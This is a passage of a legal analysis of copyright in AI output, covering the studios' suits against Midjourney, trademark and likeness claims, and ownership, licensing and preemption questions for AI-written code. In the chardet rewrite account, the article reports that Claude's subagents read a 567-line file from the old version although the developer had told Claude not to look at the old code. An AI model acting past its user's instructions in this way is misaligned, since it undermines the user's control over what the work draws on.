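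The studios accuse Midjourney of making derivative works as well as copies. Midjourney could have argued that wholly AI-generated pictures cannot be derivative works, because the Copyright Office says they are not "works" at all. Even if a court agreed, Disney's separate right to control copies would still cover a picture that reproduces Yoda's face, ears and robe.

### Midjourney's defenses

In its answer to the Disney complaint, Midjourney (2025) listed seven affirmative defenses. None of them is that its pictures lack copyright.

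The first is fair use. Midjourney says it trained its models on billions of publicly available images to extract statistical information, and it cites two June 2025 rulings that described the training of language models as highly transformative. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) explains why the studios focused on output rather than training. Judges had accepted training partly because the results did not resemble the books used, and that argument is hard to make when the output is a recognizable picture of Darth Vader.

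Midjourney also says that its software makes each picture from scratch instead of retrieving a stored image. This may matter to the claim about training, but it is not much of a defense for the output, because an artist who draws Darth Vader from memory can still infringe.

Midjourney's argument about lawful uses is better. People may want a picture of a famous character for noncommercial fan art, social commentary or criticism, and Midjourney says it cannot know which pictures infringe until an owner complains. Fair use depends heavily on what someone does with a picture. But a user's good reason for making a parody does not necessarily excuse a company that charges $10 to $120 a month and displays users' pictures on its website.

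Midjourney complains that the studios never sent it the addresses of particular pictures, which US law expects copyright owners to do when they want a website to remove users' material. Websites that respond properly to such notices are generally not liable for what users post. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg disagreed about whether this protection covers an image generator. One of them, Robert Rosenberg, pointed out that Midjourney created these pictures itself, unlike YouTube, whose videos come from its users.

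Midjourney also argues in its defense that the studios are hypocritical, because dozens of its subscribers have studio email addresses. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some information about their own use of AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that the judge rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or privileged.

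### The company, the user and a stranger

Three people or companies could be liable for one generated Yoda, and the suits directly test only the first.

| | What they do | Possible liability | Do the suits test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Generates and displays the picture | For its own copying, or for its users' copying | Yes |
| The user | Enters the prompt and posts the result | For making or posting a copy, unless fair use applies | Only through the studios' fallback claim |
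| A stranger | Prints the picture on T-shirts | For printing and selling copies | No |

The studios have not sued any users. But Midjourney can be liable for its users' infringement only if they infringed, so the court may have to consider what users did when it decides the fallback claim. Midjourney describes their work as "an elaborate and time-consuming process", which closely resembles Jason Allen's account of his 624 prompts. Authorship and infringement have different tests, though. An author has to determine the expression, while an infringer only has to make or cause a copy, so someone who types "Yoda" may infringe without being an author.

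The clearest case is the stranger who sells T-shirts with the Yoda picture, because that person is making new copies of Disney's character. Believing that AI pictures are free to take may reduce the damages but is not a defense. Neither the user's permission nor a CC0 label helps, because the user never owned Yoda. The stranger may need permission from two studios if a picture combines their characters. *Scooby-Doo and the Case of Stolen IP*, a note in a Loyola law review, describes one such picture from the Warner complaint, which shows Batman with R2-D2 on a *Star Wars* planet.

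#### The dispute over users' copying in 2026

In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* to limit internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. Midjourney responded in July by asking Judge John Kronstadt to reject the studios' claim of contributory infringement, meaning liability for helping or encouraging others to infringe. Midjourney argued that there was no evidence that it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to make it, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026). The argument about display is hard to reconcile with Midjourney's public Explore page, where the studios say they found hundreds of pictures of their characters.

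According to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026), the studios replied in August that their complaints were "replete" with allegations of intent. Midjourney answered that the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement. The studios have an easier case for encouragement against MiniMax, a Chinese company that Disney, Universal and Warner also sued, because it advertised its video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket".

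Courts are still working out what *Cox* means for AI companies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a suit in which Nvidia argued that its AI development software was a general-purpose product, like internet service. The judge let the contributory infringement claim continue because Nvidia had allegedly included scripts that downloaded a collection of copyrighted books. The studios could make a similar argument about Midjourney features such as the Explore page.

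The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Even if Midjourney wins it, two claims will continue: that the company made the copies itself, and that it is liable for vicarious infringement, which means profiting from copying that one has the power to stop. The parties had until August 19 to try private mediation, but they had evidently not settled by late September, when they were still arranging to exchange evidence.

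If the court accepted Midjourney's position that users make the copies and that Midjourney is not responsible for them, the studios could sue only the users over the output.

### Trademarks, faces and voices

Someone may have trademark rights as well as copyright in part of a generated picture. The Decoder's headline *Disney and Universal sue Midjourney over AI copies of trademarked characters* is misleading, because the complaint contains only copyright claims. A trademark is a sign that identifies which company a product comes from, and it can last as long as the company keeps using it. The first Superman comic, from 1938, will enter the public domain in the United States in 2034. Even then, a seller who puts Superman's "S" shield on a T-shirt may face a trademark claim if buyers would take the shirt for an official product.

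Trademarks can also appear in generated pictures by accident. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced distorted versions of the watermarks that Getty Images puts on its photographs. Getty sued Stability AI in Britain as well as the United States, and in November 2025 the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that some of these watermarks infringed Getty's trademarks. The judge called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". They concerned particular examples from early versions of the software, and she had no evidence that anyone in Britain had generated a watermark with later versions.

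A real person who is recognizable in a generated image may also have a claim. TechRound's *Why Cartoon Network Suing AI Startup* notes that one generated Batman in the Warner complaint closely resembles Christian Bale's version in *The Dark Knight*. Warner can sue over the character and the costume. Many American states also let people object to the commercial use of their face, name or voice, so Bale could have a separate claim if an advertiser used a generated picture in which he was recognizable.

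The same applies to generated speech and songs. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an advertising agency had permission to use a song that Bette Midler had made famous, but not her recording, so it hired another singer to imitate her. The Ninth Circuit let Midler sue over the imitation of her voice, even though she did not own the song. An AI-generated voice could raise the same problem even if nobody owns the copyright in the recording.

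### The Hachette book covers

Many generated pictures infringe nobody's copyright. In mid-2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a freelance artist's claims against the publisher Hachette, which he accused of using AI to turn his copyrighted artwork into covers for Sandra Brown's novels. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers.

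This is the ordinary test for pictures that are not exact copies, and the alleged use of AI did not change it. The artist had to identify original elements of his own work that reappeared in the covers. A similar subject, mood or style would not have been enough. The studios have an easier task with Yoda, because most people would recognize him at once.

The headline indicates that the dismissal was provisional. A finding that the covers do not infringe the artist's work would not put them in the public domain, because Hachette could still own a copyright in whatever its designers contributed, including the arrangement of each cover.

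### An expired novel and a generated picture

A publisher that uses a picture from an image generator usually has no way to tell which of the billions of training images influenced it. The publisher therefore cannot confirm that any American copyright in those sources has ended, as it could by checking the date of a British novel of 1890. Even the studios' lawyers needed Midjourney to hand over its training data before they could examine it. An order of September 29, 2026 requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used for several versions of its models into storage that the lawyers control.

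An image generated to illustrate a public-domain story may still contain a copyrighted character. Anyone may publish the Brothers Grimm's tale of Snow White, but Disney's 1937 film remains under copyright in the United States until the end of 2032. If a publisher asks an image generator for Snow White to illustrate the original tale, the result may copy the film's version of her. An editor would probably notice that, but would be much less likely to recognize a figure copied from a little-known illustrator. A web search for similar pictures may reveal a close match, but finding none does not prove that the image is safe to publish.

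A human illustrator whose picture resembles an existing one does not infringe if they never saw the earlier picture, because they have not copied it. It is less clear that a publisher could use this defense for a generated picture, because the model may have trained on an image that nobody at the publisher has seen. The publisher can at least ask a human illustrator what they were looking at.

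## AI-written software: what protects code without copyright

More money depends on copyright in software than in any other kind of AI output. A copied AI video is a single post, but a program may be a company's main asset, and its license fees and sale price are usually based on the company owning the copyright. If no human determined the code's expression, the code may not be copyrighted at all. The company can still keep the code secret, control access to it and bind its customers by contract. It is unsettled whether states may give the company stronger protection, because federal law stops them from creating their own version of copyright.

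### How much new code AI writes

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall. Engineers approve the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Guadamuz lists similar statements from other companies, including OpenAI, where Greg Brockman put the share at roughly 80 percent, and Microsoft, whose chief executive estimated in early 2025 that AI had generated 20 to 30 percent of the code in its repositories. The Microsoft figure is probably well out of date.

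On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, AI agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

None of these figures shows how much code lacks copyright. A pull request may change one line or thousands, and programmers reject some of them. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated on average that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42 percent of their code in 2025, but copyright law may treat those two categories very differently.

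According to Guadamuz, either large amounts of software have no copyright, or the law has to accommodate the way people now write it. He then suggests a third option, that existing law already has the tools and doesn't need to change. This would require courts to find enough human authorship in programs that people build with AI.

### Architecture, edits and generated functions

Suppose an Ohio company sells scheduling software to dentists. Its engineers wrote the first version by hand in 2019, and AI agents have written most of the new features since 2025. The company still has a copyright in the 2019 code, so a rival that copies the whole program infringes that copyright even if the rest is unprotected. Google's 75 percent figure also covers only new code. The unprotected share of a program grows as agents replace the older code.

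The company may also own the program's architecture, the way its parts fit together. The Free Software Foundation Europe makes this argument in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), comparing a program to *Zarya of the Dawn*, in which Kashtanova owned the arrangement of the pictures but not the pictures themselves. It advises developers who want a copyright to structure their programs themselves.

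The comparison is sound, but a program's structure gets less protection than a comic's because copyright excludes systems and methods of operation. Under the test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), courts also disregard standard techniques and design choices dictated by efficiency before comparing two programs. Dividing dental software into appointments, patients and billing is about as original as listing telephone subscribers alphabetically. A more unusual design could be protected, but only if an engineer, not the agent, came up with it.

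Engineers who rewrite generated code own the copyright in what they add, if it is original enough. But many edits only correct an error and may be too slight to protect, as the Copyright Office decided about Kashtanova's changes to Zarya's lips. Reviewing and approving code adds no expression, even when it is the hardest part of the job. Engineers who give AI their own code to repair keep their copyright in whatever part of it is still recognizable in the output.

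That leaves the functions an agent writes from instructions. The instructions may be long and technical, and the engineer may test the result and ask for changes many times. FSFE reports that a court in Munich denied copyright in three AI-generated logos but accepted that successive prompts might let a user's personality show in the output. Programmers could use that reasoning, but unlike artists, they mostly use instructions and tests to specify what the output must do, which copyright does not protect. An engineer can control a function's behavior completely without choosing any of its expression. The woman in *S.O.S. v. Payday* was in a similar position when she told programmers what her company's software should do.

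Guadamuz's third option therefore works for the dental software as a whole, but probably not for a small tool that someone generates with a few requests. An employer is in no better position than its staff, because the work-made-for-hire rule transfers only what an employee authored.

### What the company keeps

Trade secret law does not require an author. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers code that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Act does not stop a rival from developing the same code independently or reverse engineering it from a lawfully obtained product. Protection ends when the code becomes generally known.

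The table shows how the company might respond if a rival obtained a feature that AI had generated entirely.

| How the rival gets the code | Trade secret claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| An employee leaks it | Yes, against the employee, and against a rival that knew or should have known | Against the employee |
| The rival breaks into the company's server | Yes | None, unless the rival had agreed to terms |
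| A customer extracts it from the app, although the license forbids this | Uncertain | Against the customer |
| The company publishes it by mistake and it spreads | Probably lost | None against strangers |
| The rival watches what the program does and generates its own version | No | Only if the rival agreed not to |

If a rival can get nearly the same function by giving an AI a similar prompt, a company will struggle to show that secrecy gave its own version any value. A large system that took months of testing is a much better candidate for trade secret protection.

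A company can keep its code secret most reliably by running it on its own servers, so that customers see only the results. Breaking into a server can violate federal computer-crime law whatever is stored there. A company that sends its code to customers can encrypt it, but the encryption has less legal protection when the code has no copyright. Section 1201 of title 17 prohibits breaking a digital lock that controls access to "a work protected under this title", which means a copyrighted work. Code that AI generated entirely does not qualify on its own, although the company could rely on the section if the same lock also protected its copyrighted 2019 code.

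Even a valid copyright would not help with the last row of the table. The developer Brandon Thomas reportedly used the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to help recreate seven of Adobe's creative programs, including a counterpart to Photoshop. The project says it worked from public specifications and from observing how Adobe's software behaves, without copying its code. Guadamuz (2026) points out in *Recreating Adobe* that nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude generated. If the project's account is right, Adobe's copyright does not prevent others from copying its programs' functions, and Thomas may have little copyright in the result.

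### "Right, title, and interest, if any"

Many companies assume they own AI-written code because the AI provider's terms give it to them. In its terms of use as of 2025, OpenAI told customers that they owned the output and assigned them all of its "right, title, and interest, if any". Anthropic's terms had a similar clause, with the same qualification.

The words "if any" are there because an assignment transfers only what the assignor has. If nobody authored a function, OpenAI has no copyright in it to give the customer, just as Thaler could acquire none from his machine.

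The clause still settles any dispute between the provider and the customer, and it would pass on any right the provider turned out to have in a country such as Britain or Ukraine. But it does not let the customer sue a stranger for copying. OpenAI's terms also warned that other customers might receive similar output, which the assignment did not cover.

This could matter when the dental software company is sold. Buyers usually ask the seller to promise that it owns the copyright in its software. A seller that relies on OpenAI's clause to make that promise may breach the contract, even though OpenAI transferred all the rights it had.

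The same terms prohibited customers from using output to develop competing AI models. Like Suno's terms, they do not bind a stranger who finds the output on a public website.

### Copyleft needs a copyright

An open-source license lets everyone copy and change a program on certain conditions. The MIT license requires little more than keeping its notice. A copyleft license, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code under the same license. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that copyright owners can enforce the conditions of an open-source license, because a user who ignores them is copying without permission.

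If the code has no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy it. FSFE concludes that nobody can apply license terms, including copyleft terms, to such code. A company could take an entirely AI-generated program, remove the GPL notice and sell a closed version.

The programmer might instead try to enforce the GPL as a contract. In 2022, in a suit against the television maker Vizio, a federal court in California accepted that a promise to provide source code can be a contractual duty separate from copyright. The difficulty is showing that the copier agreed to the license. Version 3 of the GPL applies to a "copyrightable work" and treats modifying or distributing the program as acceptance, because doing either without a license would infringe copyright. Someone who copies uncopyrightable code can reasonably argue that they never needed the license.

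Most AI-written changes go into existing programs, where copyleft remains much stronger. The Software Freedom Conservancy, the nonprofit that brought the Vizio suit, says in its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* that changes to a copyleft program must carry the program's license because of both copyright and the license's contractual terms. A company that distributes the modified program still has to release the source, but a third party who takes only the generated part may owe nothing.

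The Conservancy recommends using copyleft for new AI-assisted code while courts work out the law. This is sensible because the license will protect whatever a person wrote, but it cannot create copyright in code that has none.

### The rewriting of chardet

In March 2026, an AI rewrite of chardet, a Python library, set off a public dispute about copyleft. Chardet detects which character encoding a text uses and has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by converting Mozilla's code to Python, and released it under the LGPL, a milder copyleft license. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, wanted it to become part of Python's standard library, but the LGPL was an obstacle.

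Blanchard rewrote chardet in five days with Claude and released version 7.0.0 on March 2 under the MIT license. He kept the name and the public interface, so existing programs could switch to the new version automatically. By his measurements, it was 41 times faster than the previous version.

Two days later, Pilgrim objected on GitHub that Blanchard had no right to change the license. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes his argument that a "complete rewrite" is irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies the old program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the old code writes the new program.

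Blanchard agreed that he had not used a clean room, but argued that it is only a way to avoid copying and that he could show directly that the new code was independent. A plagiarism checker found at most 1.3 percent similarity between any part of version 7 and the previous version. The design had changed too, from dozens of detectors running in parallel to a sequence of 12 stages.

The best evidence against Blanchard is in his own records. Claude had chardet's code in its training data and could describe the old design in detail, with some mistakes. Blanchard had told Claude not to look at the old code, but its subagents (helper processes) read all of a 567-line file from version 6. Blanchard says he wrote 510 of those lines himself and that Claude had finished the detection engine before the subagents read the file.

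Corbet points out that low similarity does not prove the rewrite is independent, because a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low and most people would still call it derived. But Pilgrim would have to identify protected expression that survived in the rewrite. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, wrote that he knew of nobody who had done so and saw no basis for requiring the rewrite to use the LGPL. Willison (2026) quotes this comment in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, and leans toward accepting the rewrite but finds both sides credible. Heather Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, posting as bkuhn, was more cautious, and said the organization was analyzing the case and advised commercial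 users to call their lawyers. No lawsuit appears to have followed.

Pilgrim's objection concerns his copyright in the old code, but one of Blanchard's arguments against it weakens Blanchard's own claim to a copyright in the new code. He says that using Claude kept the implementation choices from coming out of his "muscle memory" of the old code. If Claude made those choices, Blanchard did not author them. He designed, reviewed and tested the program but did not write the code by hand. The version history still credits all 3,931 lines to him, so it is a poor guide to authorship.

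chardet's *Changelog* (2026) labels the changes Blanchard made with AI "via Claude," and his unmarked entries are his own work. On March 24 he replaced the MIT license with 0BSD, which, unlike MIT, does not require users to keep a copyright notice. He says this "sidesteps" the question of whether AI-generated code is copyrightable, and it largely does, because users can do almost anything with the code whether or not he owns it. But 0BSD gives them only Blanchard's permission, so it would not protect them if Pilgrim turned out to be right.

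Other projects have reacted by moving toward copyleft. In November 2026, Asahi Linux, which adapts the Linux operating system to Apple computers, announced it would replace the MIT license with the GPL. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), the project complained that people were publishing its unfinished code without credit or using AI to disguise where it came from. The GPL will help against direct copying and superficial rewrites, but it will not stop a rewrite that keeps none of the original expression. Asahi also prohibits AI-generated contributions, which gives it a much clearer copyright to enforce.

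### Can a state protect what copyright does not?

The Ohio company might ask its state legislature for a right to stop strangers from copying AI-written code. But section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, a state right if it is equivalent to copyright and applies to fixed "works of authorship" within the subject matter of copyright. A five-year right against copying would plainly meet the first condition. It is harder to say whether wholly AI-generated code meets the second.

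The case for preemption is that copyright covers computer programs as a type of material, whether or not a particular program qualifies. According to the House of Representatives' 1976 report on the Act, states may not protect a work that fits the general categories even if it is "too minimal or lacking in originality to qualify". Courts have followed that approach. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that a database of telephone listings came within section 301 even if it was not original enough for copyright. Otherwise a state could give a telephone directory the protection that *Feist* denied it.

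The argument against preemption starts from the words "works of authorship". Under *Thaler* and note 134 of the Copyright Office's 2025 report, wholly AI-generated material does not qualify as one. A telephone directory, by contrast, has a human compiler. The Act also defines a work as "fixed" only when someone records it "by or under the authority of the author", so a saved file with no author may not count as fixed. Section 301(b) expressly leaves states free to regulate material outside the subject matter of copyright. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit let a state claim over a business idea proceed because copyright excludes ideas, although most other appeals courts treat ideas as within the scope of preemption.

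No court appears to have decided which reading applies to AI output. Courts seem more likely to adopt the first, because the second would let a state protect an AI-generated program for longer than Congress protects a human-written one. But the first reading requires a court to treat the same code as a work of authorship under section 301 but not under section 102, and judges who read statutes closely may resist that.

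Even if section 301 does not apply, a state law can fail because it conflicts with federal policy. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law against copying unpatented boat hulls because federal patent law had left those designs free for anyone to use. But in *Goldstein v. California* (1973), the Court let California punish the copying of sound recordings that federal copyright did not yet protect, because Congress had left the subject "unattended". The Ohio company would argue that Congress has never dealt with AI-written code. A rival would answer that the human authorship requirement is a deliberate limit, and that states may not undo it.

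Most of the company's existing protections should survive on either reading. Section 301 limits only state law, so it does not affect the federal trade secret statute. State trade secret claims usually survive too, because they require a breach of confidence or other wrongful conduct, not just copying. *ProCD* upheld a license that restricted the use of the telephone database, reasoning that a copyright is "a right against the world" while a contract generally affects only its parties.

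Other courts have been less willing to enforce contracts that only prohibit copying. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken the site's terms of service by copying its transcriptions. The Ohio company should therefore be able to enforce a confidentiality agreement with a contractor who sees its code, but it has much less reason to rely on a notice at the bottom of a public web page telling visitors not to copy the code.
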